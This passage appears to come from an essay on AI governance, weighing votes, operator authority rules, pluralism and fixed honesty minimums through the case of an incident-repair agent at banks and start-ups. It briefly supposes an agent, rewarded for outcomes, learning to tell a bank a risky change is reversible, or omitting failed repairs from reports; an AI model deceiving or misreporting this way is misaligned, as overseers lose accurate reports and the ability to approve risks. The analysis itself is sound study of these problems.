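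A single feedback record can also involve more than one kind of question. For example, an operator may reward short incident reports, and the shortest may be those that leave out failed repairs. The operator has authority over length but not over honesty, so someone has to separate the two. Many other questions fall under no party's authority, such as which of two correct explanations is clearer. The developer still needs a vote or some other way of combining judgements on those, so authority rules limit what a vote decides but don't completely replace it.

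### The default for a silent operator

Suppose a new operator connects the repair agent to its systems and writes no instructions. The operator's payment service fails that night, and an engineer types "fix this". The operator has authority over approvals but hasn't used it. OpenAI describes a default as the model's "best guess" for such cases, which leaves open how to make the guess.

The developer could use the pooled vote. If start-ups supply 70% of the feedback, the vote selects A. But most business customers' data is not used for training, so a bank that gave no feedback would get a default chosen by other kinds of customers.

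A cautious default would be C (ask only before irreversible changes). The agent could also ask the operator which policy it wants, either during the outage or at sign-up. Suppose that 70% of new operators are start-ups, that a question during an outage costs a start-up 1.5 of the usual points because nobody is awake to answer, and that it costs a bank nothing. A question at sign-up costs everyone 0.1 points:

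| Approach | If the operator is a start-up | If it is a bank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote (A) | 3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Cautious default (C) | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Ask during the outage | 1.5 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Ask at sign-up | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Asking at sign-up clearly wins if the operator answers. Among the other three the averages are close, and the vote comes out slightly ahead. But these points treat a bank's worst outcome as no worse than a start-up's. Suppose an unapproved change leaves a bank at $-L$ points instead of 0, and let $p$ be the probability that the operator is a start-up. A then averages $3p - L(1-p)$, which exceeds C's 2 points only if

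$$p > \frac{2+L}{3+L}$$

The threshold is two-thirds with $L=0$, the same as in the pooled vote, and rises to 92% with $L=10$ and 99% with $L=97$. A developer will rarely be that sure about an operator that has told it nothing, so C is the better default unless unapproved changes do little damage.

The engineer is the harder part of the case. Suppose the engineer says "fix this and don't wait for anyone". A user may settle what the operator has left open, and guidance on side effects is now a default that explicit instructions can change, so the chain of command seems to permit A. But an engineer at a bank may not have the authority to waive the bank's approval process, which the agent doesn't know about. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. The October version also tells the model to check when a person might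 not endorse a request on reflection, which would justify a question here but doesn't clearly require one.

The safest reading is that irreversible changes remain the operator's decision until the operator delegates that decision. The agent would follow the engineer's instruction but stop before any change it can't roll back. Anthropic estimates that few agent actions look irreversible, so these stops should be rare. If every possible change in an incident is irreversible, the agent would have to ask before each one, and could write instructions for a person while it waits.

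The sign-up question also has a weakness, because whoever creates the account will answer it, and at a bank that may be an engineer who dislikes approvals. The developer could require an administrator to confirm any setting looser than C.

### Pluralism, fixed minimums and negotiated standards

Researchers disagree about what such rules should protect. Pluralists want a model to preserve people's disagreements instead of averaging them. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three versions of this aim, and each would produce a quite different repair agent. Under Overton pluralism, the agent would present the range of positions people hold, perhaps by describing all four approaches and the case for each. Under steerable pluralism, it would follow whichever perspective it was given, such as the bank's. Under distributional pluralism, its choices would match the frequency of views in a population, so it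 would do A 60% of the time and B 40%.

Steerable pluralism fits authority rules because an operator's instruction is one perspective a model can be steered toward. The other two kinds of pluralism suit answers better than actions. A chatbot can set out several views of car-free streets in one reply, but an agent can't both wait for approval and go ahead. Wu and Bodhwani themselves acknowledge that aggregation can be useful when a system must finally choose an action.

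In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) accept the pluralists' criticism of averaging but argue that a fixed minimum has to come first. They want developers to train models for competence within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model may not violate a constraint to become more competent. If no helpful response satisfies all three, it should refuse.

They mainly argue that people give feedback that rewards things they say they don't want. People say they value honesty in an AI system, but in conversation they reward agreement more consistently than correction. A developer should therefore test each part of the minimum against something other than approval. For instance, it can measure accuracy with forecasting scores, and honesty by checking whether the model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. It should judge competence by how well the results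 meet the user's own goal.

Judging a model by results can reward it for lying, a problem Kazeev and Phan call the paternalism loophole. A repair agent that scored well whenever the service recovered might learn to tell a bank that a risky change was reversible, because the bank would then approve it sooner. Since such a lie might even lead to a better outcome, they make honesty a constraint that no benefit can outweigh.

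Above the minimum, they allow many differences, including in language, local conventions and defaults for missing context. The choice between speed and approval would normally be one of these, so their minimum doesn't set a default for the silent operator. It would rule out A at a bank where the law requires approval, and hiding a failed repair anywhere.

The minimum is partly flexible, however. Kazeev and Phan concede that customers would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch. The standard they consider workable is deliberately higher than the surrounding society's, so a model drafts the pitch but doesn't invent a testimonial. How much higher is a judgement about what customers will tolerate, but Kazeev and Phan insist that outright false assertions stay forbidden.

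Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025, discussed by Kazeev and Phan) also reject the idea that alignment means matching preferences. They propose that models follow normative standards that all relevant stakeholders have negotiated. Unlike voters, negotiators can give reasons and make trades. Start-ups might accept approval requirements on a payment service they share with banks in return for freedom to set the rules on their own systems. A pooled vote can't produce that agreement because it applies one ranking to every system.

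Kazeev and Phan object that parties with bad values may negotiate a bad standard, which the procedure would then seem to legitimise. For example, banks and start-ups could agree that the agent should conceal outages from account holders. Supporters of negotiation can reply that account holders are also stakeholders and should have been included in the negotiation. This reply is good in principle, but it makes the outcome depend on who decides which stakeholders are relevant, and it is hard to see how millions of account holders could negotiate.

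Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest asking what people would prefer if one of their beliefs were false. For example, one could ask an engineer who approves every confident repair report whether they would still welcome the report if the fault remained. Kazeev and Phan consider this better than ordinary feedback but still incomplete, because people's existing beliefs can distort their answers.

For the repair agent, the positions conflict less than they appear to, since all of them could allow different behaviour at banks and start-ups. They differ on who sets the limits that neither may cross. The published documents come closest to a fixed minimum with adjustable behaviour above it, and neither company negotiates that minimum with its customers.

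### Objections to authority rules

An obvious objection is that the developer writes the rules and can rewrite them. Mowshowitz pointed out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that once OpenAI had placed all its rules inside the chain of command, whoever controlled the top level could change the rest. Amending Claude's constitution raises a similar problem, and Mowshowitz begins *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* with how and when amendments will happen.

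One reply is that publication constrains the developer. OpenAI argues that written rules force it to make any change explicit, and the move of the side-effects guidance is a fair example, since an outside reader found and criticised it within days. OpenAI has also committed never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity, but this covers OpenAI's own products and wouldn't help the users of a bank's product. As with juries, the alternative to published rules is usually a hidden choice of whose judgements count.

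The public has had some influence on the Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes the February 2025 revision partly to external feedback. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that many changes since the first version had come from feedback forms, public criticism and efforts to gather democratic input, but it didn't link any particular change to these sources. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study in which more than 1,000 users gave feedback, but doesn't show that it changed the text. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now asking people where they disagree with the October version. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text, so outsiders can only advise.

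People who are neither operators nor users have even less influence. If the agent duplicates payments at a bank, the account holders lose money, but they give no instructions and send no feedback. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes the same pattern in predictive policing, where the communities most affected by the software are least able to get it corrected. He concludes that better engineering alone can't solve this, and that affected communities need institutions for contesting how a system behaves.

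Authority rules do protect outsiders. OpenAI's Spec tells the model to consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and the circumstances of the people they affect. This protection is valuable, and a vote among customers wouldn't guarantee it. But the account holders still depend on the developer to guess what they would object to, and LaCroix argues that they should be able to object themselves.

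Written rules also need interpretation. Suppose the bank's policy is "ask before every change" and a service has crashed. Restarting the service alters no code or data, so a restart may not count as a change. The October Spec asks the model to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, without obeying purely literally or privately deciding what someone "really" wants. OpenAI compares this interpretation to the way case law fills in a constitution, and gives worked examples of borderline cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

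OpenAI replies that a short list of goals would need even more interpretation and would give people nothing definite to criticise. That seems right, but a bank would still have a problem. A model learns what counts as a "change" partly from its training, and if most of the feedback in that training came from start-ups, the model may interpret the bank's rule as a start-up would. The bank can reduce this risk by listing the commands that need approval and enforcing the list in its own software.
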